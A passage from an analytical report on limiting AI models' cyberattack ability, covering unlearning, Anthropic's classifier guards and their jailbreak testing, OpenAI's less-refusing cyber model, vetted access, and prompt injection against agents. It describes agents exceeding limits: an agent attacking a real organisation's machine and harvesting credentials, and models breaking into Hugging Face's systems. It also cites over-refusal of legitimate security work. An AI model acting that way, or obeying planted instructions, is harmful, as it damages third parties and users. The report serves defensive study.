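The fresh model also reproduces the teacher's faults. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model answered only 62% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right. With the best method, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. Distillation then helped the RMU version less. Exploitation and debugging are probably at least as hard to separate as multiplication and addition.

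The main drawback is cost, because the developer has to train a model from the beginning. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

Here *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old model to replace, and *β* sets the size of the random weights. The model is unchanged when *α* is 0 and starts afresh when both numbers are 1. They then repair the damaged model by training it on the outputs of the undamaged one. A larger *α* slows relearning, but the repair then takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing.

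That is still most of the cost of a new training run, but the method requires labels for only about 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

Lee and colleagues got weaker results on a more realistic test. They applied the method to Gemma 2 2B with the WMDP biology and cyber questions, using a mild setting (*α* = 0.25). It slowed relearning under the seven kinds of attack they tried, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. They blame too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to pretrain the model. They may well be right, but nobody has shown that more repair training gives better results on a model of useful size.

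Distillation could cost much less for a developer who already planned to do it. Companies often train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one, and they could apply unlearning to the large one first. The small model would have to start from random weights, though. If it had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, it would have its own knowledge of hacking, and training it to copy a harmless model would only hide that knowledge, as happened with the bilingual model.

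### What unlearning could add to leaving tasks out

Unlearning, unlike leaving out practice tasks, could weaken a model's knowledge of attack techniques it read about in pretraining. Even a partial loss of that knowledge might make long exploits fail more often.

However, it is difficult to choose when to unlearn hacking. If the developer does it before reinforcement learning on code, the later training may bring the hacking ability back, since Doshi and Stickland recovered unlearned knowledge by training on unrelated text. If the developer waits until afterwards, the unlearning may damage the coding skill that the model has just acquired. Jiang and colleagues found that this damage can be large even when the aim is to remove only particular programs.

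Unlearning, like filtering, is more promising for closed models, which attackers can't freely retrain. Li and colleagues originally proposed it for such models, and suggested giving approved security professionals a version that kept the knowledge. For an open-weight model, unlearning alone would probably add very little, because anyone could reverse it with a short training run. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one might make the removal last, but it would be expensive enough to make filtering a serious alternative.

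Applying these results to frontier models means extrapolating from small ones. The largest model Li and colleagues used had 34 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. None of these experiments measured whether unlearning made a model worse at exploiting real software.

Unlearning has not been confirmed in any frontier model whose developer says it reduced the model's cyber capability. Anthropic may have used it on Opus 4.7, since the company did not describe its method. Briefly training the model on unrelated text would provide a useful clue, because this tends to restore a skill that a model has unlearned but should do little for one it never practised.

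## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber: keeping the capability and guarding access

Filtering, unlearning and leaving out practice tasks all take a skill away from everyone who uses the model, including the people who fix software. The rival approach, which only works for closed models, is to train the strongest model possible and control who may use its skill at attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that attackers will soon get capable AI at scale, so trusted defenders should have it first. A company can also loosen a guard for one customer or tighten it for everyone within weeks, but it has to train the model again to restore a skill missing from the weights.

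Anthropic's main example is the pair Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026. In their system card, Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards on Fable 5, the version that anyone could use.

### The two-stage guard

Anthropic first screens each request to Fable 5 with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes the text. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation and Anthropic can run it on all traffic. Anything the probe flags as suspicious goes to a second classifier, a separate language model trained for the job. The system uses the outputs of both classifiers to decide whether to block the conversation.

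A hypothetical example shows why a second stage helps. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the probe catches 99% of attacks but also flags 2% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 attacks and about 20,000 harmless requests. The slower, more expensive second model then has to read only the flagged requests. If it clears 95% of the harmless ones, about 1,000 are still blocked, or about ten for every attack, because attacks are so rare.

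To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the switch. On ExploitBench, the guard flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful for cyberattack than Opus 4.8, and did not publish separate cyber scores for it.

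The arrangement therefore relies on a model that is worse at attack. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately not trained on cyber tasks, almost never completed a browser exploit. According to Anthropic, blocked requests to Fable 5.1, released in September, still went to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 was newer. Opus 5 would have been an awkward substitute because its own classifiers block most of the same requests.

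### How well the guard held

Anthropic tested the guard with attack tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them. With their ordinary safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. An attacker whose requests are passed from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 can therefore still get help with many simple attacks, so the guard protects only the newer model's additional skill.

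Human testers had more success. AISI needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long attack. AISI called these results interim. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version of the guard, and then got a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw.

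None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for most or all cyber tasks. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single fairly simple task. Participants could not automate their attempts on a large scale or go back a step after a block, so the contest tested the guard less severely than a real attacker would. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests and that none worked.

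These results suggest that the safeguards would stop most opportunists but only delay a skilled and patient group. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That delay is still useful because it gives the company time to notice the attempts and respond.

### False alarms

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

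Classifiers often blocked Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench, whose 74 command-line tasks lean towards science and engineering. Anthropic reports that they blocked 42% of the model's calls, spread over 26% of its attempts. For Opus 5, they blocked 5% of calls, spread over 4% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered its classifiers. The attempts in which Fable 5 was blocked must have averaged at least 1.6 times as many calls as its attempts overall (42 ÷ 26), so the classifiers mainly interrupted long jobs.

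The cyber guard was probably responsible for only part of this. Fable 5 also has classifiers for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model through distillation, and for work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic does not say which classifiers fired, and the benchmark includes computational biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that the biology classifier had raised many false alarms.

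Everyday use was also much less affected than Frontier-Bench. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. That average can hide a larger effect on people whose work resembles the blocked topics. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group. She complained that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media also cited the security researcher Matt Suiche, who found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards.

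The switching also makes Fable 5 hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 24.0% overall, so the diversions helped widen its lead from one point to two.

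The wide margin may have added little safety. Opus 5's lighter classifiers caught nearly as many of Anthropic's sample harmful requests as Fable 5's did, and Anthropic's automated attacker rarely succeeded against either model. But a margin is partly meant to protect against tricks nobody has thought of yet, and a set of known examples can't measure that protection.

### Why a weaker model can have a lighter guard

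Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards gains only the capabilities that model has. Opus 5 is weaker at exploitation, so Anthropic could put lighter safeguards on it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows the same logic. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works for, how easily they could use it in an attack, and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that revealed it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

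The company sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or evading antivirus software, which it blocks;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's network as a test, which it blocks for the general public;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available models can also find, much of which it blocks as part of the safety margin;
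- benign use, such as debugging, installing patches and responding to an attack, which it means to allow.

Anthropic's distinction between easy and hard flaws makes sense as policy but is difficult to apply. A request to check a file for bugs looks the same whether the file contains an obvious mistake or one that only Mythos 5 could find, and the classifier has to classify the request before anyone knows which kind of flaw the file contains.

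For Opus 5, Anthropic lets anyone look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, a distinction that a classifier can detect more easily. It does so because someone who has the source code is often responsible for maintaining the program. Many companies distribute a program only as a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, so someone who has only the binary is more likely to be an outsider.

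This separates defenders from attackers only roughly. The source code of Firefox and Linux is public, so an attacker can search it as freely as the maintainers can. A hospital with an old device may have good reason to look for flaws in its software but have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges such cases and points blocked defenders to its vetted access programme.

Less than six weeks after Opus 5, Anthropic also allowed source-code searches on Fable 5.1, even though the underlying model was the best at exploitation that the company had released. A model evidently did not have to be weak at exploitation to get this permission. But Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, citing the newer model's greater cyber skill. Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch but more than Opus 5.

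### Fable 5 goes offline and returns

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5's public release. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says a US official confirmed that the order was an export control from the Commerce Department, and describes it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

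The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others could check the comparison.

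The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* notes that Anthropic had trained a new classifier but had not fundamentally changed the underlying model. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

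The episode counts both for and against guarding access. Anthropic fixed the flaw in its safeguards in under three weeks without retraining the model. But every customer lost access because of a single, apparently minor bypass, including the great majority who had never asked the model about security. The government would have had less reason to worry about a bypass if the model had been less skilled at cyberattack.

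### GPT-5.6-Cyber: refusal without a loss of skill

OpenAI relies more on the model's refusals. It first released GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, to 20 government-approved partners in June, according to The Next Web. On 10 August, it announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that is available only to approved users and is trained to do better at some specialised security tasks and refuse fewer of them.

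OpenAI measured the change by counting how often each model complied with an internal set of requests for advanced work, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

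Removing the outer safeguards from Sol made almost no difference for these requests, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers. Sol declined with and without the outer safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

The specialised model's skill did not rise nearly as much. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at judging the severity of newly found flaws. Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised model sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol, which turned down 98% of the exploit requests, also did better on ExploitBench, one of the hardest exploit tests available. That result was with the usual limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600.

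That combination seems odd, because a model that refuses to write exploits should fail such a test. Sol is probably reacting to how a request looks. A benchmark presents a known flaw in a contained program, whereas a request to defeat a password store sounds like theft.

The completion rate measures only whether a model responds, so an exploit that does not work could still count. OpenAI also wrote the requests in categories where security researchers had complained about refusals, so the 1.5% figure does not show how Sol treats security questions in general. Neither limitation affects the main comparison much, because OpenAI gave all the models the same kind of request.

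The small gains in skill bear on whether leaving cyber tasks out of training works. If Sol had never practised hacking, specialised training might have been expected to improve it a lot. Either Sol had already practised a lot, or practice adds little to a model with this much general ability. The second explanation would count against Anthropic's method with the Opus models. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Sol's training to tell which is right.

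OpenAI's best argument for keeping the skill is what GPT-5.6-Cyber found in real software. In Chrome's V8 engine, it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape the engine's sandbox. OpenAI reported them to Google, which fixed the problem. A model that could find bugs but not exploit them might have reported the two flaws separately and missed how dangerous they were together. In the kernel of a popular operating system, GPT-5.6-Cyber also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine.

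### Vetted access

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak and has two levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three since October 2026.

| Programme | Level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Validating exploits, advanced vulnerability research, security testing | Individuals and organisations |
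| Anthropic | Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users |

Anthropic removes limits by adjusting the safeguards around the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models according to the customer's level. OpenAI also adjusts safeguards for Daybreak Blue, but this leaves the refusals trained into Sol in place, so it had to train another model for Daybreak Red.

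An individual who applies to Anthropic for access may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie. A company's own team of testers has to name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and show evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. At every access level, Anthropic forbids some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

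Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares these checks to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests how vetting can fail. A verified customer can turn dishonest, or a criminal can steal their account. To reduce these risks, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic requires enrolled customers to let it retain their data, with a few exceptions, to watch for misuse.

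Vetting customers does not stop the model from making mistakes. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from their own misbehaviour as well as from misuse. Misbehaviour is a real concern because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests in July. The company recommends keeping models with reduced safeguards away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and having an automatic reviewer check risky actions before they run.

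### Do the limits slow defenders more than attackers?

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. This lends weight to the security executive Jaya Baloo's objection that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. A criminal can switch to an open-weight model that refuses nothing, use a stolen account, or spend a few days on a jailbreak, while a hospital's security team has to obey the terms of service and can't pause an ongoing attack to rephrase a question.

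In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz replies that critics should compare Fable 5 with Opus, because Anthropic was never going to release Mythos 5 to everyone. He estimates that the safeguards fired on about 5% of ordinary queries, sending them back to Opus. Without Fable 5, he argues, users would have kept using Opus for every query.

This answer is convincing for a programmer who occasionally asks about security. It is less helpful to a full-time security researcher, because the guard sends most of the researcher's work to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 offers little that is new. The researcher is no worse off than before Fable 5 came out, but attackers' tools have kept improving since then.

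Vetted access is the better answer for security professionals, provided it is quick and open to the right people. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Open-source maintainers and independent bug hunters can get Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real. Freelance testers who need to develop exploits can't apply for Red Team Access as individuals, however well qualified they are, even though criminals can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without being vetted.

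Nobody has measured both how much restricting access hinders defenders and how many attacks it prevents. Defenders can count their blocked requests, but prevented attacks leave no record. The companies could help by publishing how many of the accounts they block turn out to be malicious.

The benefit of a guard also depends on how far the guarded model is ahead of the best open one. For an attacker who can afford to run K3.1 Pro, the guards on Opus 5.5 withhold only the difference in skill between the two models. As that difference shrinks, the false alarms that defenders put up with become harder to justify.

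## Prompt injection against coding and computer-use agents

Vetting customers and screening their requests are meant to catch malicious customers. In a prompt injection, the customer is honest and the attack comes from text that the customer's agent reads. An agent is a model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, edit files or click through web pages. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send recent internal messages to someone outside. The attacker needs no account with the AI company and may not know who the victim is, since one web page can reach every agent that opens it.

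### Instructions and data in one stream

When an agent opens a web page, its software adds the page to the sequence of tokens that holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Markers can show where the page begins and ends, and training can teach the model to give the user's words priority, but nothing guarantees that it will.

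SQL injection is a similar, older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. A buffer overflow, like the one in the photo viewer, can also let data act as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains why those problems can be fixed and prompt injection may not be fixable. A programmer can pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs it, and some processors label memory as data or instructions. A language model doesn't separate the two internally, because it only predicts the next token.

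David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful, and that a language model may be a bad fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

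OpenAI agrees that a complete solution is unlikely. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web browser with a built-in agent, compares the problem to scams aimed at people. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the user's resignation to the CEO. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that the automated attacker finds. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published when the company released Claude Opus 4.5, had also called prompt injection "far from a solved problem."

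David C wants developers to concentrate on limiting what a fooled agent can do, while OpenAI is more hopeful about making agents hard to fool. The choice between these approaches depends a good deal on how often attacks succeed. If they worked once in a billion tries, few users would care that the developer couldn't guarantee safety.

### Why refusal training misses it

To refuse well, a model has to judge whether a request looks harmful and who is making it. Planted text can mislead it about both. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains an instruction to copy the settings file to an outside address. Copying a settings file is routine, so the instruction doesn't look harmful. If the model also mistakes it for part of the programmer's request, the model has no reason to decline and is still able to copy the file.

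Refusal training offers some protection when the planted text asks for something openly malicious, such as malware, because a model that declines such requests from users should often decline them when they appear in a file.

In Anthropic's tests, models that refused malicious users at similar rates differed widely in how well they resisted planted instructions. As coding agents, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 refused 89.4% and 89.0% of malicious requests, but planted instructions worked on Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts and on Opus 5 in 0.56%. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused 84.7% and 85.7% of malicious computer-use tasks. In a browser, planted instructions worked on Sonnet 5 in 0.93% of attempts and on Mythos 5 in 29.7%.

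Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use requests, more than Opus 5.5 did, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). But it was easier to hijack than Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work. It did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's card for the model.

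Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. This probably concerns situations that the injection tests don't cover, because otherwise it would be hard to reconcile with the model's good scores on them. Those scores therefore don't prove that the model resists malicious instructions in general. Because Opus 5.5 has a low refusal rate, it may also be less likely than earlier models to decline an openly malicious request if an injection gets through.

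### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and been nearly certain long before 200. Evidently, some situations are easy to attack and others resist every attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood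 all 200 attempts.

A low average can therefore hide a serious weak spot. Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 0.54% of 2,800 computer-use attempts, or about 15. All of them came from one of the 14 scenarios, so the attack success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. The average would understate the risk for a company whose agent does that kind of work.

Attackers can also get many attempts by reaching many agents. If 100,000 agents read a page and one in 10,000 follows its instructions, the attacker hijacks about ten agents with a single page. Actual results are likely to be closer to all-or-nothing, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same text.

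Repeating an attack against one target is risky because failed attempts to use tools can give the attack away while the attacker is still refining it, as David C points out. The attacker could do some of that refining on their own account with the same model, but they would still not know which tools, instructions and safeguards the victim's agent has.

### Results in coding, computer use and browsing

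Anthropic tested prompt injection in coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. It ran the tests with and without added safeguards. In coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes that checked what a tool returned before the model acted on it. In browsing, they were these probes and a classifier that blocked dangerous actions, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode.

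The table gives the Anthropic results for models that reason before they act. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
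| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browsing | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

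Opus 5 was far harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, but a persistent attacker eventually succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios without safeguards and a tenth with probes on. In the 11 browsing environments where any attack on Opus 5 worked, attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time.

The zeros for auto mode are impressive but don't show that the risk is gone. If attacks could break 2% of such environments, a sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time.

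Reasoning before acting did not reliably protect against prompt injection. With reasoning, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing.

Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real conditions, since an attacker can rarely practise on the exact target or make 200 attempts unnoticed. The coding test was less harsh in one respect, because Shade had learned from attacking earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have done better.

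The Opus 5 figures are a reasonable guide to roughly the most these attacks would achieve against Opus 5.5. Anthropic describes the newer model as more resistant to injection and much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse. The second change would help even after a successful injection, if it holds when the model thinks its user wants the action. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, and an open-source sandbox for the agent to work in.

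OpenAI's models did worse than Opus 5 in Anthropic's comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark, which uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan built the benchmark with AISI, CAISI and several model developers. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 20.0% and 2.0%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, two other versions of OpenAI's model, were 30.4% and 43.9%. Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model from a developer other than Anthropic, at 16.5%.

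Anthropic tested the Claude models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards that would favour its competitors. But the benchmark replays attacks that people had already found, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol is probably real for attacks of this kind, but it could be much smaller against someone who designs an attack for Opus 5.

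### What a capability reduction adds

The chance that an injection causes a particular harm has two parts:

chance of harm = chance that the agent follows the planted text × chance that it can then do what the text asks

Making a model worse at exploitation lowers only the second part, and only for harms that require an exploit. The Gray Swan scenarios cover leaked data, destroyed data, unwanted payments and compromised systems, and only compromising a system is likely to require an exploit. The table adds misused passwords and lists what would limit each harm.

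| Harm | What the hijacked agent has to do | Effect of weaker exploitation skill | A permission that would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Read a file and send it | None | No access to private files, or no way to send anything out |
| Deleted files | Run an ordinary command | None | Read-only access, with backups elsewhere |
| Unwanted payments | Fill in a form | None | A person approves each payment |
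| Misused passwords | Find a password and log in | None | Temporary logins that work only for the task |
| Escape from a sandbox, or attack on another machine | Often, exploit a flaw | Success is less likely | No connection to other machines |

For the last row, capability matters a good deal. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 completed an exploit in about 0.5% of runs and Opus 5 in 24%. Multiplying these rates by the injection rates in coding gives a rough idea of how often an attempt would end in a working exploit:

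Opus 4.8: 7.03% × 0.5% ≈ 0.03%

Opus 5: 0.56% × 24% ≈ 0.14%

By this estimate, Opus 5 is about four times as likely as Opus 4.8 to write an exploit for an attacker, even though it is far harder to hijack. It is about one-thirteenth as likely to leak data, which both models are capable of doing. The estimate is crude because an exploit can take hundreds of steps, during which the user might notice or the model might return to its original task. It also ignores the classifiers, which should block many requests for exploits whether they come from a user or a file.

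By the same arithmetic, a modest reduction in cyber capability would add little protection. If leaving out cyber tasks explains all of Opus 5's shortfall against Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, it lowered the chance of a finished exploit by a quarter. The chance of an injection succeeding in coding fell by more than nine-tenths from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and that improvement protects against every harm in the table.

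An attacker could also write an exploit beforehand with a stronger model and have the hijacked agent download and run it, which requires no exploitation skill from the agent. But the attacker usually can't see the victim's machine, so the prepared exploit may not work on it. Reducing the agent's cyberattack ability would then matter, because an agent that can study the machine and adapt the exploit is more dangerous than one that can only run what it receives.

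Weaker exploitation skill also makes a sandbox more likely to contain an agent hijacked by planted text. If the agent could exploit the Linux kernel as Mythos Preview did, it might get past limits that the kernel enforces.

A lack of hacking skill alone gives little protection against the harm prompt injection can cause. Haiku 5.5 is an example. It achieved arbitrary code execution in 4 of 410 runs on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and a pre-release version completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage attacks, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. But Help Net Security notes that most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness to injection on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use. A hijacked agent that can operate email and online banking through a screen can misuse them without an exploit.

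### Limiting what the agent may do

An incident during testing in January 2026 shows how much harm an agent can do with a password. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's machine because it misidentified the machine as part of a hacking exercise. The model found a file containing a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Nobody had planted instructions for the model, but a hijacked agent could use a password in the same way, and a model trained without exploits would still be able to log in with one.

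The testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Other software has to enforce an agent's permissions, because a sentence in the prompt cannot stop an agent that is mistaken about its situation.

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who fools the agent can use every tool the agent has. It follows that when an agent processes text from some person, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would lose access to the user's files and payments until it had finished with the email. This works whether or not the model recognises the attack, so it would have worked equally well on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

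The rule makes agents less convenient to use. The Record notes that the rule came from a discussion on social media, where its author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". People want an agent to read a customer's message, look up the order and send a refund. That job exposes an agent with real privileges to a stranger's text. A designer can often split such a job. The agent might read the message and prepare the refund, while ordinary software checks that the amount matches the order and a person approves anything unusual.

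OpenAI recommends a weaker version of the same idea to people using the Atlas browser. They should keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, give it narrow tasks, and read each confirmation request before approving it. Confirmation is useful for rare actions such as payments, but someone who has to approve 50 routine steps a day will probably stop reading the requests.

A coding agent could sensibly run in a sandbox that contains only the project, holds no production passwords, and can connect only to the sites the agent needs. A hijacked agent could then leak or damage that project but not much else.

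The agent still needs permission to change the code, so planted text could lead it to add a subtle vulnerability to the user's own program. This takes ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove from a model. A person, or another model that hasn't read the planted text, has to review the code before the company ships it.
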